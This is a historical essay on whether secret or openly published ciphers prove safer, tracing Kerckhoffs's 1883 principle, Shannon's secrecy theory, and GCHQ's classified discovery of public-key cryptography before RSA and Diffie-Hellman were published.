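# Secret and Openly Scrutinized Cryptography: The Record from 1883 to 2026

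## Kerckhoffs's principle and the terms of the comparison, 1883 to 1949

Cryptography is the practice of transforming messages so that only someone who holds a particular secret can read them. The method is called a cipher, and the study of how to break ciphers is called cryptanalysis. Intelligence agencies and some companies design ciphers in secret, and only a small staff of experts sees and checks the designs. Academic researchers mostly publish theirs, so anyone can attack the design and publish the attack. Secretly designed ciphers have protected mobile phone calls, transit cards and police radios, while published ones protect most web traffic.

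Arguments over whether secrecy or open scrutiny produces safer ciphers usually go back to January 1883, when Kerckhoffs, a teacher of German in Paris, published the first half of *La cryptographie militaire* in a French military journal. The article set out what an army should demand of its ciphers. One of those demands, still known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

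### Keys and the cost of guessing them

Every practical cipher has two parts. The algorithm is the method of encryption, which all users share and which stays the same between messages. The key is a short secret that the correspondents add and can replace. The American cryptologist Friedman (1961), in *Codes and Ciphers (Cryptology)*, made the same distinction between a constant "general system" and a variable "specific key". In the Caesar cipher, the algorithm shifts every letter along the alphabet, and the key is the number of places. Only 25 keys change the text, so anyone who knows the algorithm can try them all in a few minutes.

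Cryptographers call this brute-force search. Modern keys are strings of bits, and n bits allow 2^n different keys, so each added bit doubles the work. The times below are for trying every key; on average, the searcher finds the right one halfway through.

| Key length | Number of keys | One machine at a billion guesses a second | A million such machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | a thousandth of a second |
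| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years | 72 seconds |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ years |

Even the million machines would need nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe to get through the 128-bit keys.

A cipher has n-bit security if the best known attack on it takes about 2 to the power n steps. Key length sets the maximum for n, but a poorly designed cipher can have far less security than its key length allows. For example, a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using a scrambled alphabet as the key, has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. This is equivalent to a key of 88 bits, and the billion-guess machine would need some 13 billion years to try them all. Kerckhoffs solved an example with a pencil. He assumed that the most common symbol stood for E, the most common letter in French, and noticed a three-letter word that began and ended with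 it. Only "été" would fit, which gave him the T. He worked out more letters from the neighbouring words and soon had the whole sentence, which was 31 letters long. The mathematician Claude Shannon later calculated that about 30 letters of English are enough to leave a cipher of this kind with a single solution.

The pencil solution was a ciphertext-only attack, since Kerckhoffs worked from the scrambled text alone. In a known-plaintext attack, the analyst also has some of the original text, perhaps because messages open with a standard phrase, and compares it with the matching ciphertext to look for the key. This is much easier, so the significance of an announced break depends heavily on which kind of attack was used.

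The difference matters most for stream ciphers, which turn a key into a long run of bits, the keystream, and combine it with the message. Each 1 in the keystream flips the corresponding message bit, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. The receiver generates the same keystream from the same key and flips the bits back. An eavesdropper who knows that the message was 1011 and sees the ciphertext 0010 can therefore immediately work out the keystream, 1001. A good stream cipher makes it infeasible to work back from a stretch of keystream to the key. Its users must also never encrypt two messages with the same stretch of keystream, because an eavesdropper who combines the two ciphertexts cancels out the keystream and is left with a mixture of the two messages.

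Hardware designers often build keystream generators from shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells that each hold one bit. At every tick, each cell passes its bit to the next, and a new bit computed from some of the others enters at the empty end. A single register with a simple rule for computing the new bit is easy to solve from its output, so designers combine several registers or make them step irregularly.

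### Armies, telegraphs and captured codebooks

Kerckhoffs was responding to the telegraph. For centuries couriers had carried enciphered letters between a few correspondents, who looked up words in a shared codebook. Guillot (2013), in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, describes how the telegraph changed the job from protecting single messages to protecting a whole communication system, with many operators at many levels of command. Kerckhoffs himself distinguished a cipher for a brief exchange between a few people from the method an army needs. The army's method must serve its commanders indefinitely, and they cannot change their conventions whenever they please.

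France had also just lost a war. German obituaries of the officer who found the French telegraph cable in the Seine in 1870 described how much the besiegers of Paris had gained because the army inside could not write securely to the generals in the provinces. Kerckhoffs was unsure how far to believe the German journalists, but he had other examples. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. More recently, the war ministry in Paris had received an enciphered dispatch while the head of its cipher office was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer solved it within a few hours.

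The French army of 1883 still used a codebook. Kerckhoffs quoted General Lewal, who wanted every commander of a regiment, column or post to have a cipher, but each additional copy of a secret book made it more likely that the enemy would obtain one. Suppose each holder has a one per cent chance of losing the book to the enemy during a campaign. The chance that the enemy gets a copy is then about five per cent with five holders and about 95 per cent with three hundred. Kerckhoffs observed that, in practice, the need for secrecy confined enciphered correspondence almost entirely to commanders-in-chief.

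He therefore asked six things of a military cipher:

1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", in the translation given by Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*.
3. The correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
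5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the system's tables, codebooks and machines, which he called its material part. The key still stayed secret. He argued that if too many people hold a system that requires secrecy, any engagement in which one of them takes part may compromise it, even if no clerk is treacherous.

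The principle rests on how hard it is to recover when a secret is lost. Correspondents who lose a key can agree on another. An army that loses its codebook has to compile, print and distribute a new one, probably in the middle of a campaign. Guillot's general rule is to keep secret whatever is easiest to change. Kerckhoffs wrote of keys that can be changed at will and commanders' conventions that cannot, though he never put the argument together quite so neatly.

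Kerckhoffs also considered key changes a poor remedy. Some officers were content with a cipher that could resist solution for three or four hours, since wartime orders soon lose their value and the correspondents could always change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that a besieged commander's letters to a relieving army stay valuable for longer, and that an enemy who solves one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. He thought it would be a mistake to rely on correspondents to change their keys during a long campaign.

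Boak (1973) later took a position closer to the officers'. *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of classified lectures for new staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA), argued for ciphers that an opponent would find too costly to attack, with the strength matched to the message. An artillery spotter might need only a slip of paper that keeps a target secret for a few minutes.

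Kerckhoffs remarked that everyone already agreed a cipher should work with the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use, but that his other requirements were disputed. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, find it ironic that the disputed requirements have lasted while the agreed ones have become largely irrelevant. That seems to understate the importance of ease of use. Boak warned the NSA's designers against security features so elaborate that customers would give up and send their messages in the clear.

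### Shannon's version

Claude Shannon, then at Bell Labs, made the principle a starting assumption of a mathematical theory. His 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, each with a probability. To keep the mathematics tractable, he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows every transformation and the probability of every key, but not which key the correspondents chose. Cryptographers shorten this to "the enemy knows the system" and call it Shannon's maxim.

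Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the cipher system, and he had two answers to the objection that real codebreakers often do not. If the enemy cannot tell which of several known ciphers the sender used, one can count the choice of cipher as part of the key. This adds little to the key, about 1.6 bits for three equally likely ciphers and only ten for a thousand. The method fails for an entirely new design, because the enemy cannot assign it a probability. For that case, Shannon argued that his assumption was "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, because a designer has to expect that someone will eventually discover the system. He did not estimate how long that takes, although the practical case for secret designs depends entirely on it.

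Shannon also proved that a cipher can achieve perfect secrecy against such an enemy, meaning that intercepting the ciphertext does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message. This requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages, which in practice means a random key as long as the message. Kerckhoffs had conceded that a mathematically unbreakable cipher was impossible under his conditions, and he was right for long messages and a key that a soldier can memorise.

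Ciphers that use a short key to encrypt long messages can provide only what Shannon called practical secrecy, which depends on how much work it takes to break them. Designers can rarely prove that a cipher takes a lot of work to break, so they mostly rely on skilled people having tried and failed.

### Three claims under one name

It matters a great deal who tries to break a cipher, but later writers have read more into the 1883 article on this question than it contains. They treat three separate claims as one: that a design should not depend on its own secrecy, that its owner should publish it, and that outsiders will find errors that insiders miss. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two.

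The confusion is understandable, since more people cite the article than read it. Caraco, Géraud-Stewart and Naccache (2020), in *Kerckhoffs' Legacy*, write that cryptographers "ritually" mention it, and Gantmann and Akhawe admit to citing the principle in several talks before reading the text. *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, connects Kerckhoffs with the slogan "no security through obscurity", which the essay's author helped to spread from 1990. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, a draft for the internet's technical standards body, quoted Kerckhoffs's demand in French while arguing for open discussion of flaws. Steven Bellovin later corrected the record in RISKS Digest (2009), a mailing list on computer failures, writing that Kerckhoffs had not advocated publishing the system, only that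 it should be secure even if compromised.

This reading fits the numbered requirement but goes a little too far for the article as a whole, because an army that followed Kerckhoffs's advice would in effect have published its cipher. Two pages after his list, he told the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a system that its military schools could teach openly, that pupils could describe to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy.

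Kerckhoffs wanted ciphers in the hands of more officers, and he wanted those officers to learn codebreaking so that they would stop making the blunders that give away keys. His reasons had nothing to do with strangers improving the design. He also did not follow his own advice. He closed the second half of the article by praising a new cipher machine, then before the military telegraphy commission, that he believed met all his requirements, but he said that propriety kept him from describing it. Guillot notes the contradiction. Kerckhoffs laid down only the engineering claim as a principle.

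Still, Kerckhoffs was a fairly good example of the claim about outsiders. He was a language teacher telling the army that its professors recommended ciphers any experienced codebreaker would solve within an hour. He blamed the lack of serious published work on codebreaking, and he denied that exposing the weaknesses in print made him a bad citizen. Guillot credits the article with helping to revive the subject in France, where 24 books and pamphlets on cryptology appeared between 1883 and 1914, compared with six in Germany. He thinks this gave France a notable advantage in the First World War. The counts are only suggestive, because they leave out anything the German army wrote and kept secret.

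The agencies accepted the engineering claim. In 1961 the NSA reprinted Friedman's encyclopedia article for training, marked "for official use only". Friedman wrote that a message should stay unreadable to an enemy who knows the general system but lacks the key. An agency can accept this and still publish nothing, because the requirement is only that the cipher stay secure if the enemy learns its design. Secrecy then adds protection to a cipher that should be secure without it.

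Designers who assume that the enemy has the design may still have reasons not to publish it, although publication would reveal nothing new to such an enemy and might bring in more people to check the design. Shannon wrote that the enemy would know the system *eventually*, and until then the enemy has extra work to do. Bellovin strongly suspected that cryptanalysis is much harder without the algorithm, though he added that people have managed it. An agency that reads other countries' messages has a further reason for secrecy, because those countries could copy a good published cipher, which Kerckhoffs did not mind. Boak described the NSA's aim as a "net advantage", in which it protects American communications while exploiting the opposition's.

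That choice leaves fewer people to check a design. Boak told the NSA's codebreakers that they were "a mere handful" who had to outthink perhaps a hundred times as many opposing analysts. He offered this as a reason for caution in approving designs, and he did not propose recruiting the public. James Ellis of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, later defended closed professional review outright. Publication also helps only under certain conditions. Bellovin wrote that software source code is probably more secure if published, but only when enough competent and well-meaning people have a motive to examine it. Models of when disclosure helps add other conditions, such as how easily an attacker can probe the system. *Security by Obscurity*, from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, interprets the old slogan as advice about choosing carefully which secrets to rely on, which is close to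 what Kerckhoffs wrote.

### What exactly is secret

"Secret cryptography" can mean a hidden design, a hidden discovery or a hidden break, and the harm falls on different people in each case.

The French codebook was a secret design, as were the phone, card and radio ciphers of a century later. Users of a secret design bear the risk, because they depend on whatever checking took place in private, and the protection that secrecy adds lasts only until someone captures a copy or takes a device apart.

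According to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon's own theory was first a classified memorandum dated 1 September 1945 (the published paper's footnote has 1946). A small group of cleared researchers had it for about four years before everyone else. The delay did not weaken any cipher, but it hurt scientists without clearance, who could not build on the work and might have spent those years repeating it.

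A secret break is useful only while the victims still trust their cipher. In the sixteenth century, as Kerckhoffs related, the mathematician Viète solved the enciphered letters that the French king's Catholic opponents were sending to Spain, and the king followed their intrigues for nearly two years. The English inventor Charles Babbage later worked out how to attack ciphers that switch between several alphabets, which many people thought unbreakable. He had made his advances by 1846 but never published them, and the Prussian officer Friedrich Kasiski published a method in 1863. Perhaps Babbage was too restless to write up his work. Guillot also mentions the possibility that someone asked Babbage to keep quiet during the Crimean War.

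If the design is also secret, its owner may never learn of a fault, because outsiders can't report one and an enemy who finds one won't. The French codebreaker Georges Painvin broke a German field cipher that Fritz Nebel had designed in the First World War. According to ARCSI (2019), the bulletin of a French cipher association, Painvin told Nebel when they eventually met that he had been reading most of the messages. Those present remembered that Nebel was baffled and could not believe it.

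## British intelligence's secret discovery of public-key cryptography, 1969 to 1997

Between 1969 and 1976, three staff members at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, worked out how two people who share no secret can send each other messages that nobody else can read. GCHQ told its allies but kept the discovery from everyone else until December 1997, much longer than the roughly four years that Shannon's theory of secrecy spent as a classified memorandum. By 1997, American academics had found and published the same methods, which had spread across the internet.

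Cryptographers now call the idea public-key cryptography because the key that encrypts a message can be public while the key that decrypts it stays private. GCHQ called it non-secret encryption. James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked in the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG), the part of GCHQ that supplied ciphers to the British government and armed forces.

### The trouble with carrying keys

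Kerckhoffs wanted a cipher that many officers could use, and he assumed they could agree on a key. By the 1960s, agreeing on keys had become the expensive part. In *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024), an interview for the finance research firm G-Research, Cocks explained that the armed forces were giving cipher equipment to lower and lower levels of command. Every device needed keys that someone had to deliver by hand, store carefully and later destroy. If a thousand users share one key, an enemy who captures a single device can read everyone's messages, but giving each pair of users its own key takes 499,500 keys.

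In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis recalled that it seemed obvious that sender and recipient must share some knowledge that an interceptor lacks, so nobody was looking for a way round it. Then he came across a Bell Telephone report from October 1944, by an author he could not identify, that described an unusual way to protect a telephone call. The recipient adds noise to the line while the other person talks. Anyone who taps the line hears the noise, but the recipient knows what noise he added and can subtract it. An interceptor with an identical telephone at the same point on the line still hears only noise, and one who adds more noise just ruins the call.

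The scheme had practical drawbacks and nobody used it. But it showed that a caller could communicate secretly without a key, which everyone had believed was impossible. Ellis concluded that a recipient can be in a special position simply by taking part in the encryption.

### Ellis's three tables

One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether ordinary digital messages could work the same way, and within a few minutes he had a proof that it was possible in principle. He wrote up the proof for his colleagues in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970).

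A cipher machine with no random element always gives the same output for the same input, so one could in principle write out its behavior as a look-up table. Ellis imagined three such tables, M1, M2 and M3, and let the enemy have copies of all three. M1 is a list of numbers in random order. M2 is a grid in which each column scrambles the possible messages differently. M3 is another grid, whose columns undo the scrambling done by the columns of M2.

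For example, the recipient picks the number 2 at random and keeps it secret. The second entry in M1 is 7, so he sends 7 to the sender. The sender finds the entry for the message in column 7 of M2 and sends that entry back. The recipient looks it up in column 2 of M3, which is designed to reverse column 7 of M2, and reads off the message.

The interceptor has seen the 7 and the reply but does not know which column of M3 to use. To find the column, the interceptor could search M1 for the 7, but M1 is in random order. Searching column 7 of M2 for the reply would also work. If keys and messages are 100 bits long, either search takes up to 2^100 steps.

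Ellis saw that this might look like cheating, because he let the users build tables with 2^200 entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth, while ruling out a much shorter search for the interceptor. He answered that nobody would build the tables, which served only to show that functions with the right properties exist. He hoped that some practical formula would behave the same way.

He claimed only that this was an "existence theorem". The tables would be a counterexample to any supposed mathematical law against such ciphers, so there was no point in looking for one. His own attempts at a practical version had failed, although they had seemed "tantalisingly near to success at times". One route he suggested was to replace M1 with a particular function and use a process that only someone able to invert that function could reverse. He ended by hoping that people proficient in such matters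 would find a solution.

Ellis later blamed his weak number theory. Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography* quotes a colleague who remembered him as exceptional at new ideas, though they sometimes came with some rubbish to sort through. The colleague also thought GCHQ would be in real trouble if everyone were like Ellis.

### Cocks's method

Nobody at GCHQ found a practical form of the idea for almost four years, and some thought it crazy. Cocks joined in 1973, leaving a doctorate in number theory at Oxford unfinished. In an interview with the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalled that his mentor, Nick Patterson, described the problem to him one afternoon in very mathematical terms. He had the basis of a solution that night, about six weeks into the job. He thinks it helped that he did not realise how many people had already failed.

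Cocks needed an operation that is easy to do and hard to undo, and he chose multiplying two large primes. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out a method that uses remainders, where "x mod N" means the remainder when x is divided by N.

1. The receiver picks two primes, P and Q, and sends their product N to the sender. P must not divide Q − 1, and Q must not divide P − 1.
2. The sender writes the message as a number M smaller than N, computes C = M^N mod N and sends C.
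3. The receiver finds a number P′ for which P × P′ leaves remainder 1 on division by Q − 1, and a number Q′ for which Q × Q′ leaves remainder 1 on division by P − 1.
4. The receiver computes C^P′ mod Q and C^Q′ mod P. These are the remainders of M on division by Q and by P, and only one number below N has both.

If P = 5 and Q = 7, then N = 35. To send the message 2, the sender computes 2^35, which is 34,359,738,368, and divides by 35. The remainder is C = 18. The receiver can use P′ = 5, because 5 × 5 = 25 is one more than a multiple of 6, and Q′ = 3, because 7 × 3 = 21 is one more than a multiple of 4. Then 18^5 mod 7 = 2 and 18^3 mod 5 = 2. The only number below 35 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by either 7 or 5 is 2, the original message.

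The method relies on Fermat's theorem that raising a number to the power Q does not change its remainder on division by Q. M^N, or M^(P × Q), therefore has the same remainder as M^P. Raising that to the power P′ gives the remainder of M itself, because the remainders of successive powers repeat every Q − 1 steps and P × P′ is one more than a multiple of Q − 1. The same argument, with P and Q swapped, gives the remainder of M on division by P.

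An interceptor who could factor N into P and Q could do everything the receiver does. Factoring 35 is trivial, but Cocks estimated that factoring N would take about N^(1/4) steps, or 10^50 for a 200-digit number. The work of encrypting and decrypting grows only as a small power of the number of digits. Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factor, so the method needs larger primes than his estimate suggests, but it still works.

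Cocks also pointed out that in a known-plaintext attack, an enemy who guesses some of the messages learns nothing useful about the rest, since anyone can produce matching pairs of message and ciphertext. Ellis had already noticed a related danger in 1970, that an interceptor can check a guess by encrypting it. An interceptor who suspects that the message is 2 can compute 2^35 mod 35 = 18, and if the ciphertext is also 18, the guess was right. Ellis's remedy, padding predictable messages with random material, is still necessary.

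Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, the academics who later found this method, named it RSA after their initials. In RSA, the receiver publishes N and an exponent e, and keeps a private exponent d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). The sender computes C = M^e mod N and the receiver computes M = C^d mod N. Setting e equal to N gives Cocks's method. In the example, (P − 1)(Q − 1) is 24, and d can be 11 because 35 × 11 is 385, one more than 16 × 24. The receiver can therefore skip P′ and Q′ and compute 18^11 mod 35, which is again 2.

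Ellis called the differences between Cocks's scheme and RSA superficial. RSA lets the receiver choose a small exponent e, which makes encryption fast, whereas Cocks's sender has to raise the message to a power as large as N. But Cocks's scheme decrypts faster because it uses two smaller calculations, a shortcut that users of RSA also adopted.

### Williamson's two schemes

Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks, came to Ellis a couple of months later with a different method. It resembles sending a box back and forth with two padlocks. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. The box stays locked in transit, and neither person has to send a key.

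*Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a scheme that encrypts messages using secret powers. The sender raises the message A to a secret power k and sends A^k. The recipient raises this to a secret power l and returns A^(kl). The sender cancels k with a matching power and sends A^l, and the recipient cancels l in the same way to recover A. This works because the order in which the two apply their powers makes no difference. The drawback is that the message must be transmitted three times, encrypted differently each time.

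The second scheme creates a shared key instead of encrypting a message. Two people publicly agree on a base and a modulus, say 2 and 19. One secretly picks 5 and sends 2^5 mod 19 = 13. The other secretly picks 7 and sends 2^7 mod 19 = 14. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, which gives 14^5 mod 19 = 10 and 13^7 mod 19 = 10. Both now hold the key, 10, which neither of them sent.

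An interceptor who sees 13 and 14 could find the key by working out which power of 2 gives one of them. This is quick with a modulus of 19, but trying every power is infeasible when the modulus is hundreds of digits long, and security then depends on nobody finding a good shortcut. Finding the power is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the scheme is called Diffie-Hellman key exchange, after the two Americans who published it.

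### What GCHQ made of it

According to Cocks in Chalkdust, GCHQ thought very seriously about how to use the method but turned it down after concluding, correctly for the time, that it was too expensive. Computers were so slow that the method would have needed special-purpose hardware, and the aim had been to save money.

*Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976) was a belated reply to those cost estimates. Williamson reckoned that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to run the second scheme and give the two ends 1,600 bits of key. That is far too slow for encrypting long messages directly, which was the use he had in mind, though he thought special hardware could reach telegraph speeds. But 1,600 bits is more than enough for the key of a conventional cipher. People now mostly use public-key methods this way, delivering a short key through a slow exchange and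 then encrypting everything else with a fast conventional cipher. Ellis had mentioned "remote key setting" in 1970 as one very valuable use.

Williamson thought that GCHQ could build the system with existing technology, but he wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption". He could not prove that breaking his method would take an interceptor any particular amount of work. He admitted that GCHQ had no such proof for its ordinary ciphers either, but the lack of one still worried him. He also had a trick for producing more bits of key than the two ends transmit. He felt that it must have a flaw, but he couldn't find one and asked whether anyone else could.

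By then, GCHQ had passed the work to its American counterpart, the NSA. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's article from the NSA's history centre, describes an NSA memorandum of October 1976 in which Andrew Arenth traced the idea to Williamson's top-secret paper of 1974. Arenth was assessing the damage after two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, described the same idea in public that June. Ellis had looked at their paper in July and confirmed that what they wanted was possible. He also judged that they had little idea how to do it, but he was wrong, and they had a method a month later.

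GCHQ had not dropped the idea altogether. In December 1977 Ellis reported in another internal paper, *The Authentication Problem*, that people were now considering non-secret encryption for possible applications, and that many of them feared spoofing. An enemy who controls the line can replace the recipient's N with their own, decrypt and read the reply, and encrypt it again with the real N before passing it on, without either end noticing. Ellis had seen in 1970 that an interceptor could pose as the recipient by keeping the real one out of the exchange. By the time he returned to the problem, others had published much of the answer.

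### The open rediscovery, 1976 to 1978

The academics had civilian users in mind. Hellman expected computers and communications to merge, and he thought businesses and private citizens would need encryption that no government would supply. Strangers trading over a network need a way to establish a key without waiting for a courier to deliver it.

Ralph Merkle devised a first version of public-key cryptography as a student at Berkeley in 1974. One side sends a million small puzzles, each of which hides a label and a key. The other side picks one at random, solves it, and announces its label. An eavesdropper has to solve about half a million puzzles, on average, to find the matching key. The scheme gives its users a much smaller advantage over an eavesdropper than GCHQ's methods do. Merkle's article did not appear until 1978, after he had joined Hellman's group at Stanford. Diffie and Hellman's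 *New Directions in Cryptography* came out in November 1976, and the RSA report followed from MIT in April 1977. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that *Scientific American* described RSA that August and that 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report.

| Idea | First dated GCHQ paper | First open account | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | about 6½ years |
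| Method based on factoring (RSA) | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Exchange of powers (Diffie-Hellman) | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 3 months |
| Digital signatures | none released | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | none |
| Knapsack encryption | none | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | none |

Ellis wrote that Williamson had thought of the exchange long before he wrote it up, and Williamson called his note "much-delayed". But the note is dated the same month that, according to Bomgardner, Diffie and Hellman found their method. So the British claim to have had Diffie-Hellman exchange first rests largely on what Ellis remembered, unlike their claim to have had RSA first, which rests on a dated paper.

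Digital signatures were the most important thing missing from the GCHQ papers. With RSA, the owner of the private exponent d can compute S = M^d mod N and publish S alongside the message M. Anyone can then use the public exponent e to check that S^e mod N equals M. Only the owner could have produced S, so the signature shows who sent the message and that nobody has altered it. Signatures also help against spoofing, because a trusted authority can sign a statement that a given N belongs to a given person.

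Cocks's mathematics would have supported digital signatures in 1973. The receiver could already compute the private exponent, and could have signed a message by applying it first instead of last. None of the released papers from the 1970s mentions this possibility. When Ellis praised the symmetry of RSA in 1987, his reason was that it simplifies the equipment. He had promised not to discuss specific applications, so his silence about signatures proves little, but it is hard to see why the earlier papers would have left them out if anyone had thought of them.

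### What secrecy cost

GCHQ developed Cocks's method and Williamson's second scheme in secret, but both were sound, and the academics who arrived at the same mathematics found nothing in it to correct. The worse error was in the openly published work. Merkle and Hellman's knapsack scheme, based on the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, was weak. Shamir was able to break its basic version in 1982 because the scheme was in print.

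GCHQ lacked a reason to believe in its own result. Diffie and Hellman had no proof that their method was secure either, and wrote only of the "apparent difficulty" of computing discrete logarithms. But once they had published, anyone who doubted the method could try to break it, and each year that no one broke it made it more credible. Williamson could ask only his colleagues. Campbell remarked in the 1999 article *Going to War over Prime Numbers* that an academic in Williamson's position could have turned to the best people anywhere in the world.

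Campbell overstates how alone Williamson was. He describes Williamson asking for help from "someone who knows more number theory than myself", but in the original note Williamson said this only about choosing a suitable size for the field. He also mentioned that several people, including Patterson, had told him any finite field would do. GCHQ had good number theorists but fewer people who knew the new theory of how much work a computation must take, which Williamson said was the gap in his own knowledge. He cited a published paper on the theory that he could not follow, and secrecy prevented him from telling its author why he wanted to know.

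Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, accepted that GCHQ had the mathematics but argued that it never understood the significance, because an army can distribute keys through its chain of command and soldiers rarely need to write to strangers. He was probably right that GCHQ overlooked the importance of digital signatures. However, he was wrong to add that the British did not see the method as an answer to key management, since both Ellis and Cocks gave that as its whole purpose.

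The same idea was much more useful to people with other problems. Campbell describes an American who designed systems for verifying arms control treaties. He first learned of the technique from *Scientific American*, when the public did, and started work on it immediately. By 1986, RSA was running inside monitoring boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The NSA had known of the British work for years, but word of it apparently never reached an American weapons expert who could use it. Cocks also learned of RSA from *Scientific American*, which he happened to read one lunchtime.

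Campbell also wrote that the secrecy had made the world less secure, and quoted Schneier wondering whether it had delayed the end of the Cold War. Such a delay seems doubtful, because the boxes were in place nine years after the magazine article, and Campbell's account does not show that treaty negotiations were held up for lack of the mathematics. Even after publication, civilian use grew slowly. Bobby Inman, who ran the NSA from 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the academics' ideas were adopted much later than he had feared, because "there was no demand" for encryption outside governments. Schneier dates the first military device with public-key cryptography, a secure telephone called the STU-III, to the 1980s.

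GCHQ's secrecy therefore probably delayed everyone else by a few years, at a time when computers could barely run the methods. The delay was that short only because other people rediscovered the methods and published them. GCHQ gave no sign that it would ever have published first. Hellman's group kept presenting its work even after an NSA employee warned in July 1977 that publication might break arms-export law.

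### Ellis's case for closed communities

Ellis defended this secrecy at the start of his history. He wrote that most scientists hurry to publish because their work gains its value when others learn of it, but that cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it. Professional cryptographers therefore work in "closed communities", he explained, where they can check one another's work while keeping it from outsiders. He added that they release a secret only for the sake of historical accuracy, once it is clear that nobody can benefit from keeping it.

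The record partly supports him. GCHQ's small group was the first to discover both the concept of public-key cryptography and RSA, and it made no serious mistake. Cocks told Chalkdust magazine that GCHQ was more collaborative than a university, because people would share a half-finished idea without caring who solved it. Patterson did this when he gave an unsolved problem to Cocks, then a newcomer.

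Yet non-secret encryption is an awkward example for Ellis's argument. His 1970 proof assumes the interceptor has every table and every transmission, so publishing the method would not have weakened British messages. The secrecy instead protected the ability to read other people's messages. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, said so openly in a classified journal in 1979. As Bomgardner quotes him, he expected better commercial devices to hamper the agency's analysts, and he thought the surest hardship would be "the growing awareness and education of the world at large". Ellis never separated this reason for secrecy from the need to protect one's own ciphers.

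As GCHQ's chief mathematician, Cocks pushed for closer ties with universities because he thought the agency needed fresh ideas from people who followed current research. He sponsored research posts and set up the Heilbronn Institute in Bristol, where academics spend half their time on problems that GCHQ sets.

### The 1997 release and the doubts about it

By Ellis's own standard, GCHQ could have released the papers around 1978, when both methods were in print. Ellis wrote in 1987 that the time had come to release them, but GCHQ waited another ten years.

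Rumours were circulating by the early 1980s, when Diffie heard that Inman had claimed the NSA had public-key methods in the early seventies. Campbell suspects that Inman had been poorly briefed and was thinking of the British work. In 1982 Diffie visited Ellis in Cheltenham and took him to a pub. According to the classified memo that Ellis wrote afterwards, Diffie suddenly asked how he had come to invent non-secret encryption, and Ellis replied that it was Diffie who had invented it. The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, which follows the journalist Steven Levy, reports that Ellis added "you did more with it than we did". Both accounts may be accurate, since Ellis is unlikely to have included such a remark in a memo to his superiors.

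The immediate reason for the release was a talk Cocks was due to give in Cirencester about a new public-key idea. GCHQ expected someone to ask whether he had worked on the early versions, so it decided to declassify the work. A spokesman also connected the release with the new Labour government's drive for openness. Ellis had died on 25 November 1997, a few weeks before the release.

CESG put retyped copies of the papers on its website, said that it had not edited them and declined to supply the originals. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that this was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" because nobody could check that the terms and dates were authentic. Readers noticed that Williamson's 1974 paper describes Cocks's method as sending two bits for every bit of message, although nothing in Cocks's note doubles the length. The most likely explanation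 is that Williamson counted N as well as the ciphertext, which is correct if each N is used for only one message.

Better evidence came in March 2016, when GCHQ's director, Robert Hannigan, published two of Ellis's 1970 reports to accompany a speech at MIT, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. Baker (2016), in *UK GCHQ finally declassifies Ellis papers on public key crypto*, passed the links to a cryptographers' mailing list. The scan of Ellis's *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* is marked SECRET on its pages and has a summary that the retyped copy lacks, but the argument is almost word for word the same. GCHQ also briefly posted a scan of Cocks's note, which closely matches its retyped copy.

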